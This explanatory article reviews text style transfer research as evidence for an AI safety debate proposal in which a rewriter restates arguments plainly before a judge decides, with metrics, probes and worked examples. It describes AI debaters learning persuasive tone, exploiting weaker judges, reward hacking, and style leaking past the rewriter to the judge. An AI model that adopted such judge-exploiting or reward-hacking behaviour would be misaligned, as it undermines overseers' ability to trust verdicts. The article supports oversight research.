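# Text style transfer research as evidence on how cleanly rewriting strips presentation

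## Style, content and the proposal to rewrite debate arguments

Text style transfer is a natural language processing task in which a system tries to change one attribute of a text, such as how formal or polite it sounds, and leave everything else alone. In *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020) give the example of making "Come and sit!" more formal, which should produce something like "Please consider taking a seat." Developers want such systems for writing assistants, for chatbots with a consistent persona, and for making expert prose readable to laypeople.

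The research also bears on a proposal in AI safety in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a separate model restates both sides in one plain style before a judge decides between them. The restatement is meant to make the judge weigh what each side said rather than how they said it.

The content of a text is its claims, evidence and reasoning, together with how certain the writer claims to be. Its style, or presentation, is whatever could change without changing the content. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between them, and the disagreement has practical consequences when the text is an argument.

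### What debate rewards

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a safety method to address a problem with human feedback. People can train an AI system by rating its answers only if they can tell good answers from bad ones, and some answers are too complicated for that. In the proposed game, two systems receive the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each system to win more often against a copy of itself. To save human time, a model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of the debates.

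Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to know anything about passports beforehand, because each side had a reason to bring up facts that hurt the other's case. The scheme depends on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

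Experiments so far partly support debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate on an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Language models acting as judges mostly showed no comparable gain, and some became less accurate after the debate.

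The verdict settles the question and is also the signal the debaters learn from. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, so a debater who wins with probability *p* has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1. If a confident tone raises *p* by five percentage points whether or not the answer is right, it adds 0.1 to the expected reward per debate. Evidence that raises *p* by the same amount adds the same reward, so training will produce more of both.

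If both debaters learn the tone through self-play, the verdict will depend on substance only if the tone helps wrong answers no more than right ones. It plausibly helps wrong answers more, because they benefit more when the reader doesn't look closely.

Irving and his co-authors hoped that convincing a judge would come to mean revealing subtle arguments rather than "misleading salesmanship", but they conceded that training a system to be maximally convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) later found, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, that rhetorical tactics do shift human judges of AI debates. However, they told their debaters to use the tactics and did not test whether training would produce them. Carro and colleagues cite mixed evidence on that question. In one training experiment, the debaters learned to exploit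 a weaker judge, while in another, debate training reduced reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well without doing the task properly.

### The rewriting step

The proposal adds one model, the rewriter, between the debaters and the judge:

1. A debater writes its statement however it likes.
2. The rewriter restates it in a plain style, under an instruction to keep the content. It does the same, in the same style, for the other side.
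3. The judge reads only the restatements and picks a winner.
4. The verdict goes back as reward to the debaters, who wrote the originals.

The benefit should come from the last step. If a confident tone never reaches the judge, it cannot change the verdict, so training doesn't reinforce it. But any presentation that gets through the rewrite is still rewarded, and over many rounds of training the debaters would probably drift toward it. Debaters will also learn to replace even their strongest points if the rewriter tends to drop them, because dropped content is no longer rewarded.

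The rewriter must not favour either side, which is hard for a model that may itself lean towards one answer. Tidying up a muddled argument helps the side that wrote it, even if the only aim is clarity. The proposal also needs to specify whether debaters read each other's originals or the restatements. If they answer the originals, a rebuttal may quote a phrase that the judge never saw. If they answer the restatements, a debater may have to defend wording that it didn't choose.

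Debate experiments that rewrite the arguments are hard to find, and the nearest working version concerns consumer complaints. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models decide what remedy a complaint to a US financial regulator deserves, and tested whether the decision depends on how the complainant writes. To counter any such effect, Priest had a model restate each complaint in a plain, neutral, polite and chronological style before the decision, with an instruction to preserve every fact, claim and request, including its strength and certainty.

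For one of the deciding models, the rewrite shrank the gap between education levels by 94% and the gap between socioeconomic levels by 87%, while the model kept nearly all of its sensitivity to facts. For another, the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps. Priest also had two outside language models compare originals with rewrites from the study, which had been written under instructions to keep the facts. One flagged a material change in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%, so even the checkers disagreed about what counts as the same content. Complaints also differ from debate speeches in that the complainants had not been trained to win.

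There are alternatives to rewriting, and some take less work. One is to tell the judge to ignore delivery, as the judge's prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) does. Another is to restrict what debaters may write. *Writeup*, a progress report on early debate experiments, describes free-text debates in which the dishonest side dodged questions and took control of the "narrative flow", so the experimenters turned to more structured formats. Rewriting would be of limited help here, because restating each sentence in plain English would leave the story's order and emphasis as the debater chose them.

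### One argument, rewritten

Take a debate about why a bridge collapsed. One side writes:

> Any competent engineer will tell you the bridge failed from fatigue. The inspection log, which my opponent would rather you ignored, records a 4 mm crack in 2019.

A rewriter that cuts everything it takes for rhetoric might return this:

> The bridge failed from fatigue. The inspection log records a 4 mm crack in 2019.

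The rewrite cuts the argument from 28 words to 15. It keeps the cause of the collapse, the source, the measurement and the date, so it is good for many purposes. Whether it is good enough for a judge depends on the two phrases it dropped.

Deleting "Any competent engineer will tell you" could remove evidence for a judge who knows nothing about metal fatigue, because agreement among engineers may be the best evidence that judge has. The phrase can also be read as a flourish, since it names no engineer and mainly makes a reader who doubts the fatigue explanation feel foolish. On that reading, deleting it is harmless and is the rewriter's job. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in language models that grade answers, classes authority wording as a surface edit. Human raters saw no measurable change in answer quality when a model had added such wording, so the study counts any resulting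 change in score as bias. But its worked example is a commonsense question about a man lying on moss and looking up at trees, which readers can answer without an expert.

Read literally, the phrase means that engineers agree and that those who don't are incompetent. That may well be false, and the opponent could attack it by naming an engineer who blames the foundations. If the rewriter deletes the phrase, the opponent's reply answers something that is no longer on the page. If the rewriter instead changes the sentence to "Engineers agree that the bridge failed from fatigue," a sneer becomes a plain statement of fact, and the argument looks better supported than it was.

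"Which my opponent would rather you ignored" looks like an easier cut. It attacks the opponent's motives, and the judge has no way to check motives. Yet it also suggests that the opponent has avoided the log, and that much the judge can check against the transcript. The same judge's prompt that says to disregard presentation style also tells the judge to note dropped arguments, claims that one side made and the other never answered. So part of this insult is a legitimate move in the game. A careful rewriter would cut the motive and keep the omission:

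> The debater states that engineers agree the bridge failed from fatigue, but cites no engineers. The inspection log records a 4 mm crack in 2019. The debater states that the opponent has not addressed the log.

This version loses less but is longer than the original. The rewriter also adds a small judgement ("and cites none"), which is accurate and hurts one side.

A rewriter can also damage the remaining words. "A 4 mm crack" might become "a crack", and the judge loses the only measurement. It might become "a 4 mm fatigue crack", which supplies a link the debater never stated between the evidence and the conclusion. Replacing "records", which presents the crack as real, with "claims" would cast doubt on the log. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Text Style Transfer* (2022), an industry report on neutralising biased language, shows an edit of this kind, in which "revealed" becomes "alleged".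 Wikipedia editors made such changes for the sake of neutrality, but the changes alter how far a reader should believe the sentence.

Certainty is the hardest case. If the debater had written that the bridge *probably* failed from fatigue, "probably" would have been an honest statement of how strong the evidence was, but someone rewriting the argument in a plain style would be tempted to drop it. Some real neutralising prompts require such cuts. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026), which deals with peer reviews written by people and by AI, uses a prompt that tells a model to preserve the content of each criticism fully but also to remove modal hedges (words such as "may" and "might"). A prompt in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) has the opposite aim, making a wrong answer sound beyond dispute while leaving its "core factual claim" alone. Both prompts treat certainty as separate from the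 claim. Priest treated it as part of the claim, which is the safer choice in a debate because an opponent should be able to attack an overstated conclusion.

### Two meanings of style

Some of this confusion goes back to the word "style", which the research literature uses in two senses.

The older sense of "style" comes from linguistics, where it means how a writer expresses a meaning. Two sentences differ in style if they convey the same thing in different words. The standard example is formality, as when a writer uses full names instead of abbreviations, such as "television" instead of "TV". This is close to the sense the rewriting proposal needs.

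The other sense of style is data-driven, and Jin and colleagues report that most deep learning work on style transfer has adopted it. Whatever stays constant between two collections of text counts as content, and whatever varies counts as style. This is practical because a model can learn the difference between the collections without anyone having to define it first. The data-driven sense also captures features that a linguist's list would miss. The Cloudera report mentions the word "please", which marks politeness but which the linguistic approach would leave out because it isn't independent of content.

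The data-driven definition also counts some differences of opinion as style. The best-known case is a collection of Yelp reviews that researchers divided into a low-rated corpus and a high-rated one. A system that learns to move text from the first to the second will turn a complaint about a restaurant into praise for it, and by this definition it has changed only the style. Jin and colleagues say that sentiment in this dataset is "more of a content-related attribute", and they list it with topic and political leaning under content preferences, separately from formality and politeness. Another review of the field, *Text Style Transfer* (2020), also calls it arguable whether sentiment is style at all. The wider usage has lasted anyway. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) follow it in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, where they count as content whatever the requested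 change does not cover, so what counts as content depends on the request.

The data-driven definition of style would work badly in a debate. If one corpus held the speeches that defended correct answers and another held those that defended wrong answers, the two would differ somewhat in tone, but also in their evidence, the gaps in their reasoning and the answers themselves. A rewriter that learned to erase every difference would erase what the judge needs to find. A high score for removing "style" in a sentiment experiment is therefore weak evidence about debate, and each result from the field has to be checked for which definition of style the experimenters used.

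Even the linguistic sense of style leaves borderline cases. In their debate experiments, Liu and colleagues separated a content plan, which fixed what each debater would argue and with which evidence, from a style plan, which fixed only the wording. But two of their four tactics could not be confined to wording. Making a speech more verbose required an extra supporting reason, and anchoring, which exploits a reader's attachment to whatever comes first, required reordering information. Priest dealt with the same problem by adding a third category for structure, such as coherence and chronology, between delivery and content.

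The proposal therefore needs to measure both how much presentation a rewriter removes and how much content it loses. Measuring only lost content would give a perfect score to a rewriter that copied every argument word for word, and measuring only removed presentation would give one to a rewriter that returned a blank page.

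## How style removal and content preservation are measured

Style transfer researchers usually report how often the style changed and how much of the meaning survived. *Style Transfer in Text* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) introduced these two measures as a pair and named them transfer strength and content preservation. Earlier work on changing the sentiment of reviews had reported only transfer strength. Fu and colleagues objected that a model can score 100% on that measure by outputting only words typical of the target style.

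### Transfer strength

To measure transfer strength, experimenters train a classifier to tell texts in the two styles apart, then calculate the share of rewrites it assigns to the target style. If a system tries to make 1,000 sentences formal and the classifier labels 730 of the results formal, transfer strength is 73%.

The reliability of a style transfer score depends on the accuracy of the classifier used to measure it. Fu and colleagues tested transfer between scientific paper titles and news headlines, and between positive and negative product reviews. Their classifier labelled 98.8% of held-out titles correctly but only 84.8% of reviews. A baseline model that had learned only to reproduce its input scored close to zero on titles, as it should, since copying doesn't change style. It scored higher on reviews, probably because the classifier mislabelled some of the copies.

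A classifier also detects only the attribute it was trained on. In *Fair Transfer of Multiple Style Attributes in Text*, Dabas, Madaan and colleagues (2020) aimed to change two attributes of a sentence at once, such as how formal it is and whether it reads as written by a man or a woman. When they ran one single-attribute system after another, the later step often cancelled or overwhelmed the earlier change. They also found that 88.1% of the sentences in their gender data were informal, so a system that learned to switch gender from those sentences would also make its output more informal, which a gender classifier would not detect. Similarly, a rewriter could remove the boasting from a debate speech but add a stiff official tone, and a classifier for boasting would still give the result a perfect score.

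Some classifiers respond to features other than style. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) compares four ways of scoring how machine-written a Russian text looks. Each comparison used two texts that the same model had written from different wordings of the same task. The change in wording lowered the score on three measures and raised it on the fourth. Removing emphasis markers, without changing any words, flipped a confident verdict from "machine" to "human". The paper studies the detection of machine text rather than style transfer, but measurements of transfer strength depend on the same kind of classifier.

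### Content preservation

The oldest way to score content preservation is to count shared words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures the share of the rewrite's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, that also appear in a comparison text. It lowers the result for rewrites that are too short. In translation the comparison text is a human translation, but style transfer researchers seldom have human rewrites, so many use the source sentence instead, which gives an exact copy the highest possible score.

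Embedding similarity can give credit for synonyms. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Fu and colleagues looked up a list of 100 numbers for each word and took the minimum, mean and maximum at each position, which gave 300 numbers per sentence. If *u* is the source's embedding and *v* is the rewrite's, the score is their cosine similarity, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For reviews, they deleted sentiment words first so that the intended change in sentiment would not lower the score.

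They checked the score against human ratings of 200 rewritten titles and found a rank correlation of 0.57, which is useful but far from perfect. Random pairs of unrelated sentences scored 0.61 on titles and 0.86 on reviews. A title rewrite that scores 0.83 is only a little over halfway between unrelated and identical, and a review rewrite with the same score would be below the level of random pairs.

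Entailment models, which predict whether one statement follows from another, come closest to what a debate judge needs. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) writes *F*(*T*) for the set of facts that a text *T* expresses. A text *T*₁ entails *T*₂ when *F*(*T*₂) is a subset of *F*(*T*₁). Two texts have the same content when each entails the other, which experimenters can test by running the model in both directions.

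In the earlier bridge example, if a rewriter turns "the bridge probably failed from fatigue" into "the bridge failed from fatigue", the rewrite does not follow from the source, so the check fails in one direction and reveals the lost hedge. If "a 4 mm crack" becomes "a crack", the source does not follow from the rewrite, so the check fails in the other direction. A perfect entailment model would catch both changes, but real ones make mistakes. Still, Adeola cites a comparison of automatic measures in which an entailment-based score tracked human judgements of content best.

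### Combining the two scores

The made-up figures below are for four programs whose job is to make informal sentences formal.

| What the program does | Transfer strength | Content preservation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns every sentence unchanged | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Prints "Kindly accept our regards" every time | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Does one or the other, half the time each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
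| Rewrites most sentences reasonably well | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product, so a zero on either one gives a zero overall. Researchers therefore tend to prefer it to the ordinary average, which gives half marks to a program that does nothing. But the third program still scores 0.50, though none of its outputs is useful, because each score was averaged across all outputs before the two were multiplied. If the experimenter takes the geometric mean for each output and then averages the results, the program scores zero.

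A program can cheat on both versions by adding a few words typical of the target style to an unchanged copy of the source. Pauli and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this method can do well on both scores.

Fu and colleagues plotted their two scores against each other rather than combining them, because some uses need more style change and others need more content preserved. One of their models keeps a separate set of numbers, the style embedding, for the target style. On the title task, with the smallest style embedding, it scored 0.59 for transfer strength and 0.90 for content preservation. Enlarging both the style embedding and the decoder changed the scores to 0.28 and 0.94. The baseline that copied its input scored 0.01 and 0.98. A model with a separate decoder for each style reached 0.99 and 0.83 at its most aggressive setting.

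Each model's points trace a downward slope called the trade-off curve. A system is better if its curve lies higher, meaning that it keeps more content at the same transfer strength. Comparing two systems at a single setting each can mislead, since one may have a more cautious setting. Faults in the scores also carry over to the curve. The model with separate decoders turned the paper title "an efficient and integrated algorithm for video enhancement in challenging lighting conditions" into "an efficient and integrated and google smartphone for conflict roku together wrong". Little content seems to survive apart from the three or four opening words.

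Dabas and colleagues probably overstate the trade-off when they conclude from such results that nobody can get more style change without losing content. Pauli and colleagues calculated the correlation between human ratings of style change and content preservation in several existing datasets. It was −0.34 for review sentiment, +0.39 for formality, and +0.71 in one dataset of simplified sentences. In the latter two, rewrites that changed the style more convincingly also tended to preserve content better. These correlations don't rule out a trade-off within a single system as its settings change, but they suggest that some of the steepest trade-offs come from tasks like sentiment, where the "style" is partly content.

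### A current example with human ratings

Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *HyperStyler*, built a system that rewrites a text in the style of a particular author, given only a few sentences by that author. To compare it with other systems, they paid online raters who had passed a short test in recognising authors. For each of 100 pairings of a source author with a target author, three raters read eight texts by the target author. They then saw the source text and the rewrite, unlabelled, and picked the one they thought the target author was more likely to have written. A rewrite scored 1 if most raters picked it and 0 otherwise. Raters also scored how far the rewrite kept the meaning of the source, from 0 (not similar) to 2 (similar).

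| System | Share of style votes won | Mean content rating (0–2) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperStyler | 0.61 | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| TinyStyler | 0.59 | 1.16 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.59 | 1.07 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.47 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| ParaGuide | 0.44 | 1.20 | 0.34 |

ParaGuide kept the most meaning and changed the style least, and Llama 3.1 did nearly the reverse. HyperStyler had the best combined score, though it led TinyStyler on style by only two texts in a hundred. Its lead on style over GPT-5.4 and ParaGuide was statistically significant.

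Scores in the combined column depend heavily on the method of averaging. HyperStyler's content rating of 1.15 out of 2 is 0.575 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the geometric mean of that and its style score of 0.61 is 0.59. Shin and colleagues report 0.46, which is consistent with taking the geometric mean for each rewrite and then averaging, because every rewrite that lost the style vote would count as zero. Combined scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same method.

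The style votes are also noisy. Two of the five systems scored below 0.50, the rate at which raters would pick the rewrite by guessing. The raters hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.10. The styles may still have affected readers, since a person can be swayed by a confident tone without being able to say whose tone it is.

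Shin and colleagues also ran automatic scores, including a content score that corrects for unrelated texts scoring well. It uses an entailment model in both directions, subtracts the score that the target author's own, unrelated posts get against the source, and rescales the rest so that 0 means "no closer than an unrelated text". On blog posts, ASTRAPOP came closer to the target authors' styles than any other system, but its content score was 0.014. Its combined score was 0.06, against 0.49 for HyperStyler. Shin and colleagues had rebuilt ASTRAPOP on a smaller model than the original.

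### Whether content scores measure content

All of this assumes that the content scores measure content. Pauli and colleagues doubted this because a similarity score compares the rewrite with the source without accounting for which change the experimenter asked for. The score therefore falls both when the facts change and when the style changes as intended.

Earlier studies had found that similarity scores agreed quite well with human ratings. Pauli and colleagues suspected that this was because the good rewrites in the data also happened to stay close to the source. To test this, they built 500 new examples across six tasks, such as making a sentence more polite, more persuasive or less toxic. Each source sentence came with two rewrites. One changed the style a lot and kept the content. The other changed the style less and stayed close to the original wording, but contained a deliberate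 error, such as a swapped name, a dropped fact or an invented one. Three people rated each example, and they agreed well on content, with an alpha of 0.77.

Counting the words a rewrite shares with its source can favour a less faithful rewrite. In one example, the task was to make "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" more positive. The faithful version, "The Great Presidents of China and Brazilian strengthen important ties over lunch", shares 3 of its 12 words with the source. The version with an error, "The President of China enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady", shares 6 of its 11, although it replaces the Brazilian president with the first lady.

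The table gives correlations with human ratings of content, first averaged over five older datasets of real systems' outputs and then for the new examples.

| Content score | Older datasets | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared words) | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore (similarity of individual words in context) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT (a similarity model trained for evaluation) | 0.68 | 0.29 |
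| QuestEval (asks questions of both texts and compares answers) | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B, told which style change was requested | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Llama 3 seemed about as good as the similarity scores on the old data but was far better on the new data, where BLEU was misleading.

Pauli and colleagues also tested a cheaper method of their own with smaller models. For each word of the rewrite, a language model estimates how probable that word would be under three instructions: rewrite the source in the requested style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The method keeps the highest of the three probabilities and averages their logarithms over all *n* words:

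*C* = (1/*n*) Σ log max(*p*(style), *p*(paraphrase), *p*(repeat))

A word that is improbable under all three instructions probably doesn't belong, and it lowers the score. This method reached a correlation of 0.57 on the new data but did no better than chance on the sentiment examples.

Pauli and colleagues deliberately made their new test set hard by putting the errors in rewrites that stay close to the source, where similarity scores go wrong. The results therefore show how badly the scores can fail, but are little guide to typical performance. GPT-4o-mini generated 400 of the 500 examples, and all of them are short. But a rewriter that restates debate speeches in a plain style would produce this difficult kind of text, with much of the wording changed and perhaps one number altered.

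Only one of the older datasets consists of arguments, which people or models had rewritten to make them more appropriate. BERTScore did better than Llama 3 on the model-written rewrites (0.70 against 0.62) but worse on the human-written ones (0.47 against 0.67). In the positive-lunch example, the raters' task treated the extra praise as style, but "strengthen important ties" is a claim about diplomacy that a debate opponent could dispute.

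Mukherjee et al. (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, also found that newer metrics and language-model graders give better insight than the existing metrics. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) cautions against relying on a metric's correlation with human ratings, because those ratings are inconsistent across datasets and the correlation can therefore misrepresent how useful the metric is.

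Adeola tried to fix the embeddings by training the model on sets of three texts: an original, a rewrite with the same facts in a different style, and a near-copy with one fact changed. In one set, the original mentions a magnesium surface, the near-copy changes magnesium to beryllium, and the faithful rewrite keeps magnesium but adds phrases like "in this highly detailed scientific work". A good embedding should place the original closer to the faithful rewrite than to the near-copy. The model did so in 0.42% of 8,327 test cases before training and 29.37% after.

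That is a large improvement but still worse than chance. On a separate collection of texts in several styles, training raised the average similarity between versions of the same text from 0.79 to 0.96, which suggests the model had learned to ignore style, as intended. But the similarity of sentence pairs that contradict each other also rose, from 0.30 to 0.80, so the model was partly just giving high scores to everything. It also gave a high score to a football summary that had the right names but made false claims about one of the players.

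The trained model penalises omissions heavily. This made it worse at judging summaries, but it might suit debates, where dropping a claim does real damage. However, the faithful rewrites in its training data averaged 574 words, against 116 for the originals. A plain restatement of a speech would often be shorter than the original, and nobody has shown that the model can grade such rewrites well. For now, a large language model told which change the experimenter wanted looks like the better content grader, although Adeola and Pauli and colleagues used different tests and did not compare their methods directly.

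### Checking whether the original style is still recoverable

Transfer strength measures whether a rewrite looks like the target style, but the debate proposal depends on whether the judge, or anyone else, can still work out from the rewrite how the original was written. A rewrite can look completely neutral and still contain clues to the original's style, so better classifiers of the same kind won't fix this problem.

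Suppose a debater writes 500 speeches in a confident tone and 500 in a tentative tone, with the same claims and evidence in both sets. The rewriter restates them all plainly, but begins the confident ones with "The debater states" and the tentative ones with "The debater argues". A classifier for neutral style would accept all 1,000 rewrites because both phrases are neutral, so transfer strength would be 100%. Yet anyone who notices the pattern can identify the original tone of every speech.

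A probe tests for this. It is a classifier that tries to predict a property of the original, here "confident" or "tentative", from the rewrite alone. Leakage is whatever the probe can still recover, and with two equally common labels it is simplest to express it as accuracy above the 50% that guessing would give. (*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* uses "leakage" for something else, namely content that a system copies from the sample of the target style into its output.)

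The measured leakage depends on what the probe learned from. A fixed probe has learned only from original speeches, so it relies on words like "clearly" and "perhaps". The rewriter has removed these words, so in the example the probe would do no better than guessing, and the measured leakage would be zero. A retrained probe also learns from a batch of rewrites, each with the label of its original. It would learn the difference between "states" and "argues" and classify new rewrites with 100% accuracy, a leakage of 50 percentage points. The experimenter must test it on rewrites outside the training batch, because it could score well on that batch by memorising it.

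The automatic style scores of Shin and colleagues are closer to a fixed probe. One of them, AWAY, uses a separate embedding model, which they left unchanged throughout, to measure how far the rewrites have moved from the source author's style. The plain paraphrasing model inside HyperStyler, which aims at no particular author, scored 0.90 on AWAY, where 1 means that the rewrites have moved at least as far from the source author as the target author is. A high score doesn't show that the rewrites are anonymous, because if the paraphraser moves all of one author's texts to one new place and all of another author's texts to a different one, a retrained probe could still separate them.

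The retrained probe matches the conditions of the debate proposal better, because the judge can adapt as well as the debaters. A model that judges thousands of restated speeches can learn which small differences in wording go with which kind of original. But even the retrained probe gives only a lower bound on leakage, since a stronger classifier or a larger batch of rewrites might reveal leakage that it missed.

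The probe also needs speeches whose content does not vary with tone. If confident speakers in the test cite more evidence, a probe can predict the tone from the evidence, which the rewriter is supposed to keep, and the experimenter will mistake preserved content for leaked style. To prevent this, experimenters can write each speech in both tones from one content plan, as Liu and colleagues tried to do in their debate experiments, so that the labels track only tone. The same design works for probing both the internal codes of a style transfer system and the finished text.

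## Three ways style transfer systems strip the original style

Researchers can easily collect a million positive reviews and a million negative ones, but hardly anyone has written positive versions of the negative ones. Without such pairs, a system can't learn from examples of rewriting, so from about 2017 researchers built systems that strip the original style out of a sentence and then add the new one.

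Some style transfer systems compress the sentence into numbers and train the compression to leave out the style. Others delete the words that mark the style, and a third group restates the sentence in bland wording before restyling it. The work on compression and deletion mostly predates current language models, and its methods are now outdated. The ways it failed still matter because the rewriter in the debate proposal also has to strip the original style.

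### Hidden codes

The systems that Fu and colleagues built in 2017 have three parts. An encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers, the hidden code. An adversary, a small classifier, predicts the sentence's original style from the code alone. A decoder turns the code back into a sentence in whichever style the user requests.

Write *x* for a sentence, *l* for its style label, *c* for its hidden code and *a*(*l* | *c*) for the probability that the adversary gives to label *l*. Training minimises the sum of three losses over all sentences:

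- **Reconstruction loss**, −Σ log *p*(*x* | *c*, *l*). It is small when the decoder, given the code and the original style label, reproduces the original sentence. It adjusts the encoder and the decoder.
- **Adversary loss**, −Σ log *a*(*l* | *c*). It is small when the adversary names the right style. It adjusts only the adversary.
- **Confusion loss**, −Σ *H*(*a*(· | *c*)), where *H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly the adversary spreads its probabilities. It adjusts only the encoder. With two styles, a 90/10 prediction has an entropy of 0.33 and a 50/50 prediction has 0.69, so the encoder does best when the adversary cannot decide.

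To turn a paper title into a news headline, the system encodes the title and then decodes it with the label for news. In training, it learned only to rebuild sentences in their own style, not to change the style. The method therefore relies on the code containing the content and none of the old style. If the code still marks the sentence as a paper title, the decoder may produce another paper title despite the news label.

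### Why an adversary at chance proves little

The confusion loss measures how well one classifier can predict the style from the code at one point in training. An encoder can lower this loss either by discarding the style or by storing it in a form that the classifier doesn't currently detect. In both cases, the classifier's accuracy falls to 50%.

To find out which had happened, Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a new classifier after the encoder was finished. Their system predicted the mood of a tweet, or whether it mentioned another user, rather than transferring style. They used an adversary to keep the writer's race, gender or age out of the code. The race labels came largely from dialect, so they are close to labels for writing style.

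For mood and race, the adversary ended at 49.0%, about chance. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the codes of the same tweets, reached 56.0%, and it reached 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. For the other combinations of task and attribute, the new classifier scored between 57.3% and 63.1%, while the adversary again ended at about 50%.

The adversary did remove some information about race, which a classifier could recover with 64.5% accuracy when the encoder trained without an adversary. But for gender, the adversary lowered recovery only from 60.1% to 58.5%. Elazar and Goldberg then tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. With five adversaries, recovery of race fell to 54.8%, the lowest for that pair. With ten, the system could no longer learn its main task. One of the larger adversaries left age slightly easier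 to recover (60.2%) than with no adversary (59.4%).

Part of the remaining signal came from rare words. When a word appears only a few times, always in tweets by one group, the encoder has too few examples to learn to hide it. The tweets that the new classifiers consistently matched to the right author group contained rarer words than the tweets they classified no better than chance.

Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, ran the same check on a system of the kind Fu and colleagues had designed. They trained it on reviews with different weights on the adversarial loss, then trained a new classifier to recover the original review's sentiment from the code.

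| Weight on the adversary | Accuracy of the adversary during training | Accuracy of a new classifier on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.45% | 93.8% |
| 0.1 | 57.63% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.75% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.89% | 85.2% |

When the adversary's weight was 0.1, its accuracy was close to chance, but a new classifier could still predict sentiment from the code as well as it could with no adversary. Even at the highest weight, the new classifier did far better than chance, though worse than the 97.7% accuracy of a simple classifier on the reviews themselves.

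The numbers are much higher for sentiment than for race, gender and age, and sentiment is probably a hard case because it overlaps with content. A code that lets the decoder rebuild a complaint about a slow waiter has to record that the waiter was slow, and a classifier can infer a negative review from that. The tweet experiments suggest that the problem doesn't depend on this overlap, since a tweet's mood or its mention of another user isn't inherently connected to the author's race or age.

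*Style versus Content* (Jafaritazehjani, Lecorvé and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the overlap between sentiment and content. The researchers built five versions of a system for switching the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and classifiers recovered the original sentiment from the systems' hidden codes with 91.85% to 99.97% accuracy. This is weaker evidence against separating sentiment from content than it appears, because the adversaries judged the finished sentences and nothing in training discouraged the encoder from storing sentiment.

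The version whose code revealed the least about sentiment also kept the least content, with a similarity score of 0.860, compared with 0.817 for randomly chosen sentences. The two versions whose codes revealed the most about sentiment kept the most content, scoring 0.925 and 0.930. Jafaritazehjani and colleagues conclude that encoders remove content when they remove style. One output replaced a complaint that a cake was "extremely light and a bit dry" with praise for prime rib that was "very smooth and very reasonable".

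Five versions tested on a single dataset are weak evidence for a general law. The versions also differed in several respects, and the similarity score is based on embeddings, a type that does badly on hard cases. Human raters did agree with the score in the one comparison they made. They preferred the version that kept more sentiment in its encoding for preserving content (52.2% to 41.6%), and judged that it changed the sentiment less often (58.3% to 67.6%).

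John, Mou and colleagues, however, report in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Text Style Transfer* that style and content do separate in the hidden code when the system has extra training objectives for predicting the style and the words a sentence contains. That would be an improvement on using an adversary alone. But the claim is only as strong as the best classifier anyone has tried on the codes, and it covers only one kind of system.

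### Overwriting the style instead of removing it

Subramanian and colleagues drew a practical conclusion from their table and dropped the adversary. Their paper, later published as *Multiple Attribute Text Rewriting* (2019), lets the code contain the old style and trains the decoder to overwrite it. Training alternates between two exercises:

1. The system receives a sentence with some words dropped or shuffled, along with its true label, and has to restore the original. Since the missing words may have carried the style, the decoder learns to use the label.
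2. The system rewrites a sentence with a different label, for example turning a positive review into a negative one. It then receives its own rewrite together with the original label, and has to reproduce the original sentence.

The second exercise is back-translation, a technique from machine translation, and it creates the training pairs that nobody had collected. Giving more weight to the first exercise preserves more content but changes the style less.

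Subramanian and colleagues found that their system, which doesn't separate style from content, wrote better sentences than earlier systems that did. The review *Text Style Transfer* describes several later systems that also skip this separation. The method still changes content when the label and the content are connected. When asked to move a post from ages 18–24 to 65 and over, their system changed "You cheated on me" to "You cheated on America", and "loyalty" to "patriotism".

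For a debate rewriter, overwriting the old style is less reassuring than removing it. Even if the decoder usually ignores the old style, that style may still influence small choices of wording, and this training doesn't penalise that as long as the new style is recognisable.

### Deleted words

In *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2018) strip the original style without using hidden codes. They observed that a few words often carry the whole attribute. For example, changing the sentiment of "The chicken was delicious" only requires replacing "delicious".

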